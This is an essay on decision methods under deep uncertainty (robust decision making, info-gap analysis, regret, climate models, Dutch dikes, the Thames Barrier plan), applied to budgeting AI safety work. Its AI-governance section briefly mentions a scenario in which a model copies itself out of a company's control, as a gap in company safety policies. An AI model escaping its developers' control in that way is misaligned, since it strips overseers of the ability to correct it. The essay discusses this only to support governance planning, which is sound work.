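Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply for analysts who count probability assignments instead of futures. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact probability, no member of the credal set is the true one, so measuring how much of the set favours a plan is different from estimating how likely the plan is to be right. They are unsure how convincing this reply is, and they think it fails when analysts count futures, as most RDM studies do, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

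The objection is a good reason not to base the decision on the count, but it is a much weaker objection to scenario discovery. The statement that Plan A fails when *p* × *m* exceeds 0.17% involves no weights, and people with very different views of *p* can all accept it.

### Why settle for an acceptable result?

Mogensen and Thorstad also question the link between robustness and satisficing. An analyst could instead count the futures in which each plan is the *best* one, as in the operations researcher Martin Starr's "domain criterion". Across the 16 futures, this selects Plan A, which is best in 11 but far worse than the other plans in several of the remaining five.

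They draw on voting theory to defend satisficing. Each probability assignment in the credal set is like a voter. Starr's rule resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter chooses one favourite, while satisficing resembles *approval voting*, in which voters choose every candidate they find acceptable.

Ordinary elections are vulnerable to vote-splitting. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the combined policy appears on the ballot in two versions, its supporters may split equally between them, and the tax alone would win with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other. This matters for planning because an analyst can always divide one plan into several slightly different ones.

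The defence works only if a plan's acceptability is independent of the other options, and regret depends on them. Suppose someone proposes a Plan D that cuts operational losses to $140 million and does nothing about *p*. Under the $75 million limit, Plan B would pass in 6 futures instead of 13, though Plan B itself hasn't changed. Plan A, which was second, would tie for first with Plan D.

Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed requirement, such as a maximum expected loss. They add that if no plan could have prevented a catastrophe, every plan's regret would be small, but the catastrophe would be just as bad. RDM's developers prefer to use regret partly because decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives.

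A fixed requirement prevents new options from changing the old ones' scores, but it gives more influence to whoever sets it. If the expected loss must be no more than $1,150 million, Plan A passes in 11 futures, Plan B in 10 and Plan C in 9. At $1,500 million, all three pass in 12. At $9,000 million, the order reverses and Plan C leads with 14. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some other voting method, one that might not involve satisficing at all, might be better than approval voting.

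### A way of framing decisions

These disagreements matter less if RDM isn't meant to pick the best option. On Helgeson's view, methods for deep uncertainty mainly help people lay out a decision, including how to sort possible futures into different kinds. RDM's developers have written that it "does not determine the best strategy".

The running example supports Helgeson's view. Three reasonable rules selected three different plans, so the 16 futures didn't settle the choice. But they narrowed the argument from two very uncertain quantities to whether their product is above or below a few values.

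Framing can still introduce bias, because scenario discovery usually starts from one plan, often the one an organisation already follows, and groups futures by how well that plan does in them. A laboratory that analysed only Plan A would learn in which futures Plan A spends too little on alignment, but not in which futures Plan C would spend too much. Repeating the analysis from each plan in turn addresses this. Helgeson notes that using several framings is hard to reconcile with the view of many decision theorists that people should settle on one description of a problem before they evaluate the options.

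It is also hard to show that the methods lead to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the long-term results of plans made with RDM are not yet known, and that existing studies examine how people use and perceive the tools.

### Uses in AI governance

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that experts who rely on predictions in fast-changing times can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. He says they should instead use several models, expect to learn as they go, and work out robust solutions with decision-makers and the public. He hopes this will also repair the "fractured conversations" among these groups. The method is useful for people who work on AI risk, where experts disagree widely, because it doesn't require them to agree on a forecast first.

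So far these methods have mostly produced proposals. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies already contain triggers, such as Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings, which bring in stricter safeguards as models become more capable. But each company's triggers are internal and deal with one type of danger at a time. For instance, they don't cover a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

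Mengesha proposes a public "Scenario Response Registry". An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The public authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. The registry would apply the stress-testing used in robust decision making to how organisations respond to a crisis. It could reveal useful work that nobody is funding, but it wouldn't directly help a funder divide a budget.

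In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to American national strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its long-term options open, instead of concentrating on winning the AGI race or slowing it down.

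None of this involves running plans through thousands of simulated futures. A 2026 project proposal, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, reports finding no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance and suggests building an open model that policy groups could adapt. Gan's model of laboratory computing, which also uses regret, comes closer to such modelling than most work in the field. The proposal acknowledges that governments and companies may keep the relevant facts secret for so long that a signpost triggers only when it is already time to act. It also acknowledges that if many groups relied on the same model, they might all make the same mistakes.

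### What a model of AI catastrophe would need

The water agency's analysts had several advantages. Water that enters a river basin must flow out, evaporate or stay there, so any model that doesn't account for all of it is wrong. Modellers can use decades of rainfall and river records to reject models that can't reproduce past droughts. Engineers know roughly how much water a new recycling plant will supply. Future rainfall is deeply uncertain, but people understand the other parts of the system fairly well.

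A comparable model of AI catastrophe would have to connect alignment spending to the aims that AI systems acquire, those aims to the systems' actions, and those actions to harm. No conservation law constrains any of these links. Researchers can measure parts of the chain, but they have no record of past catastrophes against which to test the whole model. They would also need a basis for choosing each input's range, since too narrow a range hides failures and too wide a range can make every plan fail somewhere.

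An exploratory model doesn't have to be validated as a whole, which is the main reason to try one here, but it can only reveal failures that its structure allows. The 16 futures assume that alignment work either helps or does nothing. Some of that work also makes models more useful, which could bring dangerous systems into wide use sooner. If the analyst adds four futures in which the work raises *p* by the amount the table lists as its reduction, Plan C's largest regret rises from $180 million to $1,480 million, and Plan B becomes the choice under minimax regret. With the $75 million limit, Plan A passes in 16 of the 20 futures and Plan B in 15, so Plan A becomes the choice under the counting rule. Running the original model thousands more times would not have revealed either change, because every run would have assumed that alignment work can't increase *p*.

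## What the methods recommended in climate policy

Economists have tried most of these methods on climate change, which also involves both partly measurable and unmeasurable losses. Some damage grows gradually with temperature, and economists can estimate it from the effects of past hot years, though Heal and Millner caution that those estimates come from about 50 years in which the climate was nearly stable. Other losses would follow if warming crossed a threshold. These could include a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide (CO₂) would cause such a shutdown.

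Even the size of the gradual warming is uncertain. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual rise in average temperature if the amount of CO₂ in the air doubles. *Risk Management and Climate Change* (Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues, 2012) reports that published estimates of the chance that it exceeds 4.5°C ranged from less than 2% to more than 50%.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Kunreuther and colleagues calculated that limiting CO₂-driven warming to 2°C would require emissions to fall by 1.3% a year if climate sensitivity is 2°C, and by 4.4% a year if it is 3°C. If sensitivity is much above 3°C, cutting emissions would not be enough, and governments would later have to remove CO₂ from the air or offset its effect. Uncertainty about the highest values of climate sensitivity therefore hardly changed what a government aiming for 2°C had to do at the time.

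### Three rules on one climate model

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, compared three decision rules on DICE, a simple and widely used model of the climate and the world economy. Economists use it to find the *abatement* path (the share of emissions to cut in each period) that maximizes total utility over time, with future utility counting for less than present utility.

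McInerney and colleagues added a threshold to the model. If CO₂ passes a critical level, which depends on climate sensitivity, the Atlantic circulation shuts down permanently and the world loses part of its output every year from then on. They treated four quantities as uncertain:

- climate sensitivity
- how fast emissions per dollar of output fall
- the damage from a shutdown, which averages 1.5% of world output but could be several times higher
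- whether the circulation responds to warming at all, with a 50% chance either way

Eleven values for each of the first three quantities and two for the last give 2,662 futures, all with equal weight.

One rule was to maximise expected utility. Another gave part of the weight to the worst futures:

score = β × average utility in all futures + (1 − β) × average utility in the worst 1%

This is close to Ellsberg's rule for ranges, with β again measuring trust in the probabilities. The remaining rule maximised expected utility but required average utility in the worst 1% of futures, about 27 of them, to stay above a set floor. McInerney and colleagues used this average because the single worst future usually gets worse as the analyst samples more futures.

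Under expected utility, the possible shutdown hardly affected the recommended policy. Abatement rose from about 15% of emissions in 2015 to 40% in 2100. With all the weight on the worst 1%, abatement started above 20%, reached about 80% in 2100 and ended emissions around 2135.

McInerney and colleagues also examined a utility floor between these extremes. They set it at 55 on a scale where 0 is the worst future without abatement and 100 is the best such future. The resulting abatement lay between the other two paths. It greatly improved the worst futures and kept average utility high. Protecting the worst futures as far as possible improved them only slightly more and greatly lowered average utility. The weighted rule and the floor produced the same trade-off, so a decision-maker can choose either the weight or the floor, whichever is easier to justify.

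The decision rule also changed the value of information. Suppose people learn in 2075 whether the circulation responds to warming. Someone maximising expected utility would barely change course, because they had given the threshold little weight. Someone who cares only about the worst 1% of futures would also change little, because those are mainly futures with high climate sensitivity, which require fast emissions cuts whether or not the circulation is at risk. But someone using the intermediate floor would speed up or slow down cuts depending on the answer. McInerney and colleagues valued the discovery for this person at about 20% of one year's world output, or roughly $12 trillion.

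The safety budget works in a similar way. Suppose the weights are still 45% on *p* = 0.01%, 45% on 0.1% and 10% on 1%, and a study could show which value of *p* is right before the money is spent.

| Rule ($ million) | Choice without the study | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Plan B | 1,566 | 1,504 | 61 |
| Same, but no more than $9,000 million if *p* is 1% | Plan C | 1,611 | 1,504 | 107 |

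The limit makes the study worth almost twice as much, because with the study the decision-maker has to pay for Plan C only if *p* turns out to be 1%, instead of in every case.

These climate results depend on the model as well as the rule. In a study that used an earlier version of DICE, which projected more CO₂, the same threshold did raise the recommended abatement. McInerney and colleagues also note that they included only one threshold, and that warming might cause the Greenland ice sheet to disintegrate much earlier. They do not say which rule a government should use.

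### Info-gap analysis and robust decision making compared

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap analysis and robust decision making (RDM) to the same emissions paths. According to Sniedovich's review of a 2011 draft, they used the modified version of DICE, with four strategies and the same number of futures, 2,662. The two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations".

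Hall and colleagues found that the methods order the analysis differently, since only info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate. They also found that the methods treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities differently. The running example shows the difference over gains and losses most clearly. If *p* is only 0.01%, Plan C costs $167 million more than Plan A. An RDM analyst who uses regret would count this extra cost against Plan C. An info-gap analyst with a loss limit of $1,500 million would not, because Plan C easily meets the limit when *p* is that low. Info-gap analysis deals with good outcomes separately, through opportuneness.

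Info-gap analysts assign no probabilities to the values in their sets, but RDM analysts can test a strategy against several probability distributions. Kunreuther and colleagues note that RDM analysts also sometimes calculate how likely a scenario would have to be before a different strategy became preferable. A decision-maker can then compare that threshold with published estimates, as with the break-even probabilities for Plans A, B and C.

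Sniedovich asked why anyone would search outwards from an estimate in such a small problem. Four strategies in 2,662 futures make 10,648 combinations, which a computer can check one by one. The criticism is fair and applies equally to a safety budget with a handful of plans. The draft also left out the formula for scoring the strategies, which came from a separate computer program, so Sniedovich could not check the results.

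RDM can help design a policy as well as set its strength. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) uses it to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that performs well across many futures.

### A hundred models

Both comparisons relied on one basic model. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models from published components, including five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models and five ways of estimating damage. They found the best policy under each model, tested each policy in all 100 models, and selected the one with the smallest maximum regret.

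That policy ends net CO₂ emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% are still emitting after 2100. Under the selected policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and does not exceed 2.6°C in any model. Across all the policies, peak warming averages 2.6°C but reaches 5°C in the worst combination of policy and model. These temperatures are averages over many runs of each model, so single runs could be hotter.

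When Rennels and colleagues gave every model equal weight and maximised expected welfare, emissions reached zero nearly thirty years later. They attribute the faster cuts to aversion to regret, but another of their results makes this doubtful. The policy with the lowest *average* regret also reached zero in 2050. Regret in each future is measured against the best achievable welfare, which is the same whichever policy a government picks. If all futures count equally, the policy with the lowest average regret should therefore also have the highest average welfare. Rennels and colleagues chose the lowest-regret policy from 100 candidates but designed a new path to maximise welfare. That difference, or the way they measured regret, could account for much of the gap.

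Their explanation of where the large regrets come from is more convincing. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times the average regret of emitting the same amount too little, and fifteen times the maximum regret. The highest regrets occurred in models where warming permanently slows economic growth, instead of reducing output only in the year the warming occurs. The running example has a similar imbalance, since Plan A's largest regret across the 16 futures is about thirteen times Plan C's.

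Rennels and colleagues left out tipping points, such as a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, and the possibility that governments will learn and adjust their policies. Including tipping points might strengthen the case for fast emissions cuts. Including learning could weaken that case if governments could make up for slower cuts later, or strengthen it if early emissions limited their later options.

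Other research also found that the rule matters. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) found that attitudes to uncertainty affect the ranking of climate policies as much as the discount factor, which economists have argued about for far longer. Kunreuther and colleagues describe a study that applied the smooth ambiguity model to the conflicting estimates of climate sensitivity and found that it supported spending more on reducing emissions.

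### The dismal theorem

McInerney and colleagues could calculate an average for the worst 1% because their model kept it finite. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) examines what happens when nothing limits how bad the worst outcomes could be. Its argument, known as the dismal theorem, has three steps.

Weitzman's argument begins with how little data there is. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve. If an analyst knows its average and standard deviation, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst still knows the average but has to estimate the standard deviation from only four observations, the chance of a result more than five estimated standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 270, because the true spread might be much wider than those observations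 suggest. Weitzman calls this large increase in the chance of extreme outcomes "tail fattening".

An extra dollar matters more to people who have less, so it is worth more in a disaster that makes people poorer. Under one common assumption, it is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth.

The last step is to multiply the value of an extra dollar in each disaster by the disaster's probability. The numbers below are invented. One set of probabilities falls quickly as the disasters get worse (a thin tail), and the other falls slowly (a fat tail).

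| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, thin tail | Product | Chance, fat tail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The sum of the products is the amount that people today should be willing to give up for one guaranteed extra dollar in the future, not counting that dollar's value in ordinary circumstances. With the thin tail, the total settles just above $1. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. Discounting at a fixed rate shrinks every row by the same proportion, so the total still grows without limit. Weitzman therefore concludes that fat tails can easily outweigh discounting.

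Nordhaus, the economist who created DICE, describes the result as an "indefinitely large expected loss" (Nordhaus 2010), which makes cost-benefit analysis unusable. If the expected loss is infinite under two policies, comparing the totals cannot show which policy is better, even if one makes a catastrophe half as likely.

In an earlier reply, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Two of these, shown in the table, are that the probabilities fall slowly enough and that the value of an extra dollar keeps rising without limit as consumption falls. If consumption could never drop below a hundredth of today's level, the fat-tail total would be only $11.

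This makes the total finite, but its size depends on where the analyst sets the limit. With a lowest possible consumption of one thousandth, the total is $111, and with one millionth it is $111,111. No data can settle which limit is right. Nordhaus is therefore correct that the expected loss need not be infinite, but a finite answer may still come mostly from an assumption about the very worst outcomes, as Weitzman's argument shows. In the running example, fixing the cost of a catastrophe at $1 trillion has the same effect as such a limit. An analyst who doubts that figure should test several others before relying on the expected loss.

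### How the IPCC reports what it does not know

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has to describe these uncertainties without choosing a decision rule. It used to describe them less consistently. Kunreuther and colleagues note that its 2007 assessment sometimes gave 5% to 95% ranges, sometimes an average plus or minus one standard deviation, and sometimes only each model's results.

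The IPCC now uses separate scales for *likelihood* and *confidence*. The likelihood scale uses fixed phrases for probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. Confidence in a finding is rated on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Authors usually give a likelihood only when they have fairly high confidence in the evidence.

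The Atlantic circulation shows why both scales are useful. In its latest full assessment of climate science, published in 2021, the IPCC judged that the circulation would very likely weaken this century. It had only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and gave no probability for a collapse. McInerney and colleagues needed a number for their model, so they assumed a 50% chance that the circulation responds to warming.

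The 2021 report also has a category for *low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes*, which are events whose probability is low or poorly known but whose effects could be severe, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or warming far above the expected range. The IPCC describes how they could unfold, often without estimating their probability, and advises governments to include them in risk assessments.

A laboratory could report *p* in the same way. The two directors who estimated it at 0.1% would then publish different findings, one with medium confidence and the other with very low confidence. A board could see the difference, but to turn it into a budget, the board would still need a rule, such as the one that requires more confidence when more is at stake.

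Planners don't necessarily use information about uncertainty, even when it is reported clearly. *Lost in Projection*, a study of climate risk and vulnerability assessments, found that deep uncertainty made up 53.8% of the general representations of uncertainty, but only two assessments (8.3%) accounted for it in adaptation decisions. One was Gibraltar's, which based its plans on where the territory is vulnerable rather than on a single emissions scenario.

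Governments can also avoid part of the problem by setting a limit. The IPCC (2007) contrasted cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the damage from warming against the cost of preventing it, with finding the cheapest way to meet a fixed limit on temperature or CO₂. With a fixed limit, such as the 2°C target, governments do not have to put a price on an Atlantic shutdown, but they still have to decide how much warming is acceptable. The equivalent for AI would be a maximum acceptable *p*, but a regulator would struggle to tell whether a laboratory had met it.

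### How far the climate results apply to AI

In McInerney and colleagues' model, moderate protection against the worst futures required a small sacrifice, and the last part required a much larger one. The trade-off is similar for AI. In the running example, moving from Plan B to Plan C adds $45 million to the expected loss with the 45%, 45% and 10% weights, and saves $380 million if *p* is 1%. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

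More cautious rules favour faster emission cuts, but they don't always favour more alignment work. Cutting emissions reduces both gradual warming and the risk of crossing a threshold, whereas each dollar spent on alignment work leaves one less for preventing operational failures. Physicists also know that emitting less CO₂ leads to less warming, but nobody has shown how much alignment research reduces *p*. When that research might achieve nothing, the most cautious rule for ranges selected Plan A, which spends the least on it.

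Climate researchers also have far better evidence about the catastrophe they study. Their models rest on physical laws that scientists have tested in many other settings. Records from ice and ocean sediments show that the Atlantic circulation changed abruptly during the last ice age, so researchers know that such a change is possible. Evidence about ancient climates also helped the IPCC narrow its range for climate sensitivity in 2021 to 2–5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, but no comparable record could narrow the range for *p*.

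Heal and Millner point out that the economic half of climate models is much weaker than the physical half. Economists can't weight their models by past accuracy, as forecasters do with election polls, because there has been too little warming to show which model best predicts its effects, and because many of the inputs are assumed scenarios rather than tested relationships. Estimates of *p* have the same weakness, without well-tested physics to support the other half of the calculation.

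Governments can also measure what they are trying to control. As Rennels and colleagues explain, peak warming depends on the total CO₂ people have emitted, which scientists can track from year to year. A government that sets a trigger at a given total will know roughly when it is getting close. No AI incident count or test score tracks *p* as closely as total emissions track peak warming.

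## What the methods recommended in flood protection

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had traditionally built dikes to hold back the highest flood on record, and this surge was much higher. The government appointed a commission to prevent another disaster, and the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam advised it. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, Van Dantzig (1956), who worked at the Centre, used expected value to calculate how high a dike should be. Flood planners have since tried several of the other methods on similar problems.

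### Van Dantzig's dike

In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder studied 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that each equal increase in height made a tide rarer by the same factor. The Mathematical Centre later estimated that a tide 75 cm higher is ten times rarer. So if the sea now has an annual chance *p*₀ of overtopping a dike, raising the dike by *X* metres lowers that chance to *p*₀e^(−*aX*), where *a* measures how quickly high tides become rarer with height.

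A flood destroys goods worth *V*, so the expected loss is *p*₀*V*e^(−*aX*) a year. At a discount rate *r*, a loss that recurs every year for ever is worth 1/*r* times the yearly amount today. Each metre of height costs *k*. Leaving out the fixed cost of starting work, which doesn't affect the best height, the total is

total cost = *kX* + *p*₀*V*e^(−*aX*) ÷ *r*

One more metre adds *k* to the first term and reduces the second at a rate of *a* times its current size. The total is lowest where the two effects are equal:

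*k* = *ap*₀*V*e^(−*aX*) ÷ *r*

Solving for *X* gives the best heightening:

*X** = (1/*a*) × ln(*ap*₀*V* ÷ *rk*)

Van Dantzig's most cautious values were *p*₀ = 0.38%, *V* = 20 billion guilders, *k* = 42 million guilders per metre, *a* = 2.6 and *r* = 2%. With these, the formula gives 2.1 metres. (His full model also allowed for the land sinking and came out somewhat higher.)

Because *p*₀ is inside the logarithm, even a large error in it changes the best height only modestly. If the true chance is ten times the estimate, the best height rises by ln(10) ÷ *a*, or 89 cm, which costs about 37 million guilders. Building too low is still a worse mistake than building too high. A dike raised by 2.1 metres costs about 108 million guilders more in total than the best dike if *p*₀ is really ten times the estimate, but only about 23 million more if it is really a tenth of the estimate.

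The formula also gives the chance of flooding that should remain once the dike is finished, *rk* ÷ *aV*. This doesn't depend on *p*₀, so engineers could decide how safe the dike should be without knowing it.

This works because extra height reduces flood risk so effectively. In the running example, the first $50 million of alignment work cuts *p* by only 10%. If each further $50 million cut the remaining risk by another 10%, making a catastrophe ten times less likely would take about $1.1 billion a year. A tenfold error in *p* could then change the best alignment budget by $1.1 billion, eleven times the whole safety budget.

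Van Dantzig knew his other inputs were also weak, and discussed them under the heading "The doubtful constants". He took the least favourable realistic value of each, as a maxmin rule requires, and calculated a dike height of 6.73 metres above the standard level. He thought that combination of values too pessimistic and judged about 6 metres to be reasonable.

Van Dantzig had no good way to price human lives either. Any value he thought people would accept as a general norm barely raised the calculated dike height, and he considered an extra centimetre for human life absurd. Instead, he doubled the value of the goods in the formula to cover lives and the wider disruption a flood would cause, which added 27 cm. He wrote that the responsible authorities should choose this factor because science couldn't determine it. He also doubted that expected value suits a country that faces so few comparable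 risks, but kept it, mainly for simplicity.

### From one dike to national standards

The commission's work led to legal standards that ranged from a 1 in 1,250 annual chance along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 in the densely populated west. Economists later found a flaw in Van Dantzig's method. He planned to restore the height that dikes lost as the land sank, which would return the chance of a flood to the same level each time, even though the value of the goods behind the dikes would keep growing. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) argues that planners should instead keep the expected yearly loss within fixed bounds, so the chance of a flood must fall as the area gets richer. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* turns this into a rule for raising dikes at regular intervals.

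In 2017, the Netherlands adopted new standards that set a maximum chance of failure for each stretch of dike, mostly between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Van Dantzig's approach considers only overtopping, as TU Delft's *Optimization Example* notes, but the new standards also cover other ways a dike can fail, such as water seeping underneath.

Two calculations determine most of the standards. One is economic and compares building costs with expected losses. The other limits individual risk, so that by 2050 nobody living behind the main dikes should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. If nobody could leave in time and a flood would kill 1% of the people in an area, the dike's chance of failing could be no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. If the economic calculation for the same dike gave 1 in 3,000, that standard would apply because it is stricter. The government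 also tightened some standards where a flood could kill many people at once or damage vital infrastructure.

An individual limit protects people whose homes are worth little, but it would be a poor guide for the safety budget. The $1 trillion catastrophe in the running example is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. Even with *p* at 1%, each of 330 million Americans would have about a 1 in 330,000 chance of dying in it each year, well within the Dutch limit. For human extinction, the same limit would require an annual chance below 1 in 100,000. That is a tenth of the lowest value in the assumed range, and no laboratory could show that it had met the requirement.

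### Van Dantzig's problem with deep uncertainty

In *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections*, Oddo, Lee and colleagues (2017) rebuilt van Dantzig's model in stages to see which uncertainties mattered. They tested dike height increases from zero to 10 metres in 5 cm steps, and from the second stage on they tested each increase in 10,000 simulated futures.

| Version of the model | Heightening with the lowest expected cost |
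|---|---|
| Van Dantzig's single values | 2.35 m |
| A range of values for each constant | 2.40 m |
| New model of sea-level rise | 2.60 m |
| New model of storm surges | 4.50 m |

Using ranges for the constants made almost no difference to the best height. The new sea-level model changed it only modestly, even though it allowed the ice sheets to start melting much faster at some unknown date, which raised the average projection for 2100 from about 0.7 to 1.2 metres.

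The storm model had by far the largest effect, even though its central estimate for a 1 in 10,000 flood was 6.8 metres, lower than the 8 metres from van Dantzig's straight line. The effect was large because 137 years of tide records leave great uncertainty about how quickly the most extreme surges become rare, and the futures with the worst surges account for most of the expected damage. Similarly, the highest of three estimates of *p* accounted for most of the average in the running example.

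The dike height with the lowest expected cost was meant to limit the annual chance of a flood to 1 in 10,000, but in some futures that chance would have been at least 1 in 100. When Oddo and colleagues tried satisficing, only 1.1% of more than 2 million combinations of height and future kept the chance of a flood below 1 in 10,000 and the building cost below 100 million guilders. Only 0.20% also kept damages below 1 million guilders. They recommend looking for a compromise between these goals instead of choosing the height with the lowest expected cost.

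Even if the models had agreed, they could have shared a mistake. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012) point out in *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that all the sea-level estimates in the IPCC's 2007 report misrepresented how ice sheets move, so the spread between the estimates understated the uncertainty. Forecasts of AI risk could also share a mistake.

### Deciding when to build

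Oddo and colleagues took their sea-level model from a 2012 study of the Port of Los Angeles by Robert Lempert of RAND, Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller. The port had to decide whether to strengthen its facilities against extreme sea-level rise at their next upgrade or wait until a later one. Lempert's team used robust decision making to look for futures in which acting early would be worth the cost. They varied how soon and how fast the sea might rise, how much storm surges might change and how long each facility would stay in use.

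Early strengthening was generally worthwhile only if several conditions occurred together, including rapid sea-level rise and an unusually long life for the facility. The researchers compared those conditions with the scientific evidence and concluded that early strengthening deserved serious consideration at only one of the four facilities they studied. The port could wait at the other three because it would have another chance to strengthen them. An AI laboratory can use the same argument to delay alignment work only if it expects another chance to do that work before a catastrophe.

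### Info-gap analysis of a dike

In a 2009 paper, Jim Hall and Hamish Harvey described an experimental info-gap analysis of a flood decision. The options they compared included waiting for better knowledge, according to the abstract, which Sniedovich quotes in *Responsible decision-making in the face of severe uncertainty*. In 2010, Daniel Hine and Hall analysed errors in flood models and in estimates of how often rivers flood. In *Robust Decisions Under Uncertainty*, a 2010 talk that covered river defences and the Thames Estuary, Hall emphasised that robustness usually costs something, so planners should compare how much robustness each option provides with what it costs.

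Van Dantzig's dike shows how favourable that trade-off can be. Suppose the total cost must not exceed 150 million guilders and only *p*₀ is uncertain. The last column shows how many times its estimated value *p*₀ could be before the total cost exceeded that limit.

| Heightening | Building cost (million guilders) | Expected flood loss at the best estimate | Total | Error the dike can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
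| 2.1 m | 88 | 16 | **104** | 3.8 times |
| 2.5 m | 105 | 6 | 111 | 7.9 times |
| 3.0 m | 126 | 2 | 128 | **15 times** |

Paying about 22% more in total lets the dike tolerate four times as much error. In the info-gap analysis of the safety budget, moving from Plan B to Plan C added almost no tolerance.

Some flood specialists share Sniedovich's doubts about starting from a single estimate. He quotes a 2009 report for the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England. The report called this approach paradoxical when uncertainty is severe. The objection is less serious for dikes than for *p*, because tide records give planners a reasonable starting estimate.

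### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates in east London that the Environment Agency closes when a storm surge threatens the city. The barrier and 330 km of walls, embankments and smaller gates protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of property, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Agency's ten-year review of the plan for these defences. The Agency published the plan in 2012 and designed it around adaptive pathways.

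The planners expected the sea to rise by a little under a metre by 2100, and also tested an extreme case in which the highest water levels rose by 2.7 metres. The review raised the main projection to 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest in the latest official set. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports more recent research that projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, and of more than 15 metres by 2300 in a "reasonable worst-case scenario" with unstable ice sheets.

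The plan doesn't depend on choosing between these projections now. Each wall's required height is fixed, and only the date for reaching it changes. According to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), defences downstream of the barrier must rise by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place, when the water level with a 0.1% annual chance at Southend exceeds 5.24 metres above the national reference level. Upstream, the trigger is how often the barrier closes. The Agency wants to close it no more than 50 times a year on average, because frequent closures leave less time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let the Agency leave the gates open on more high tides.

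Possible pathways for later in the century include improving the existing barrier, adding floodwater storage areas, building a new barrier downstream, and building one with locks for ships. The Environment Agency now lists seven options in all.

The Environment Agency decides when to act by monitoring ten signposts, including sea level, river flows, barrier closures, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. It says it reviews the signposts every five years and updates the plan every ten. By the 2021 review, one signpost, the share of defences in the required condition, had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in about five years, just below the 98% target.

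### Has the adaptive plan adapted?

The first full update came in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the new dates.

| Step | Original date | Date since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
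| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The Agency also reopened the choice between long-term options. It had favoured two of them, but a new economic review found that all the options were now much closer in costs and benefits. The Agency will reassess them by 2030.

The Agency brought the date forward by 15 years because of new projections rather than an observed crisis. By 2021 there had been no statistically significant increase in barrier closures. Most years had five or fewer, while three exceptional years had 20, 24 and 50. A planner who waited for a clear trend in closures would still have been waiting when the Agency changed the date.

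Most of the construction is still to come. A ten-year refurbishment programme ended in March 2025, and the Environment Agency expects to raise walls mainly between 2035 and 2050. The Agency has shown that it can change its dates, but it has not yet had to build a new barrier or switch from one pathway to another.

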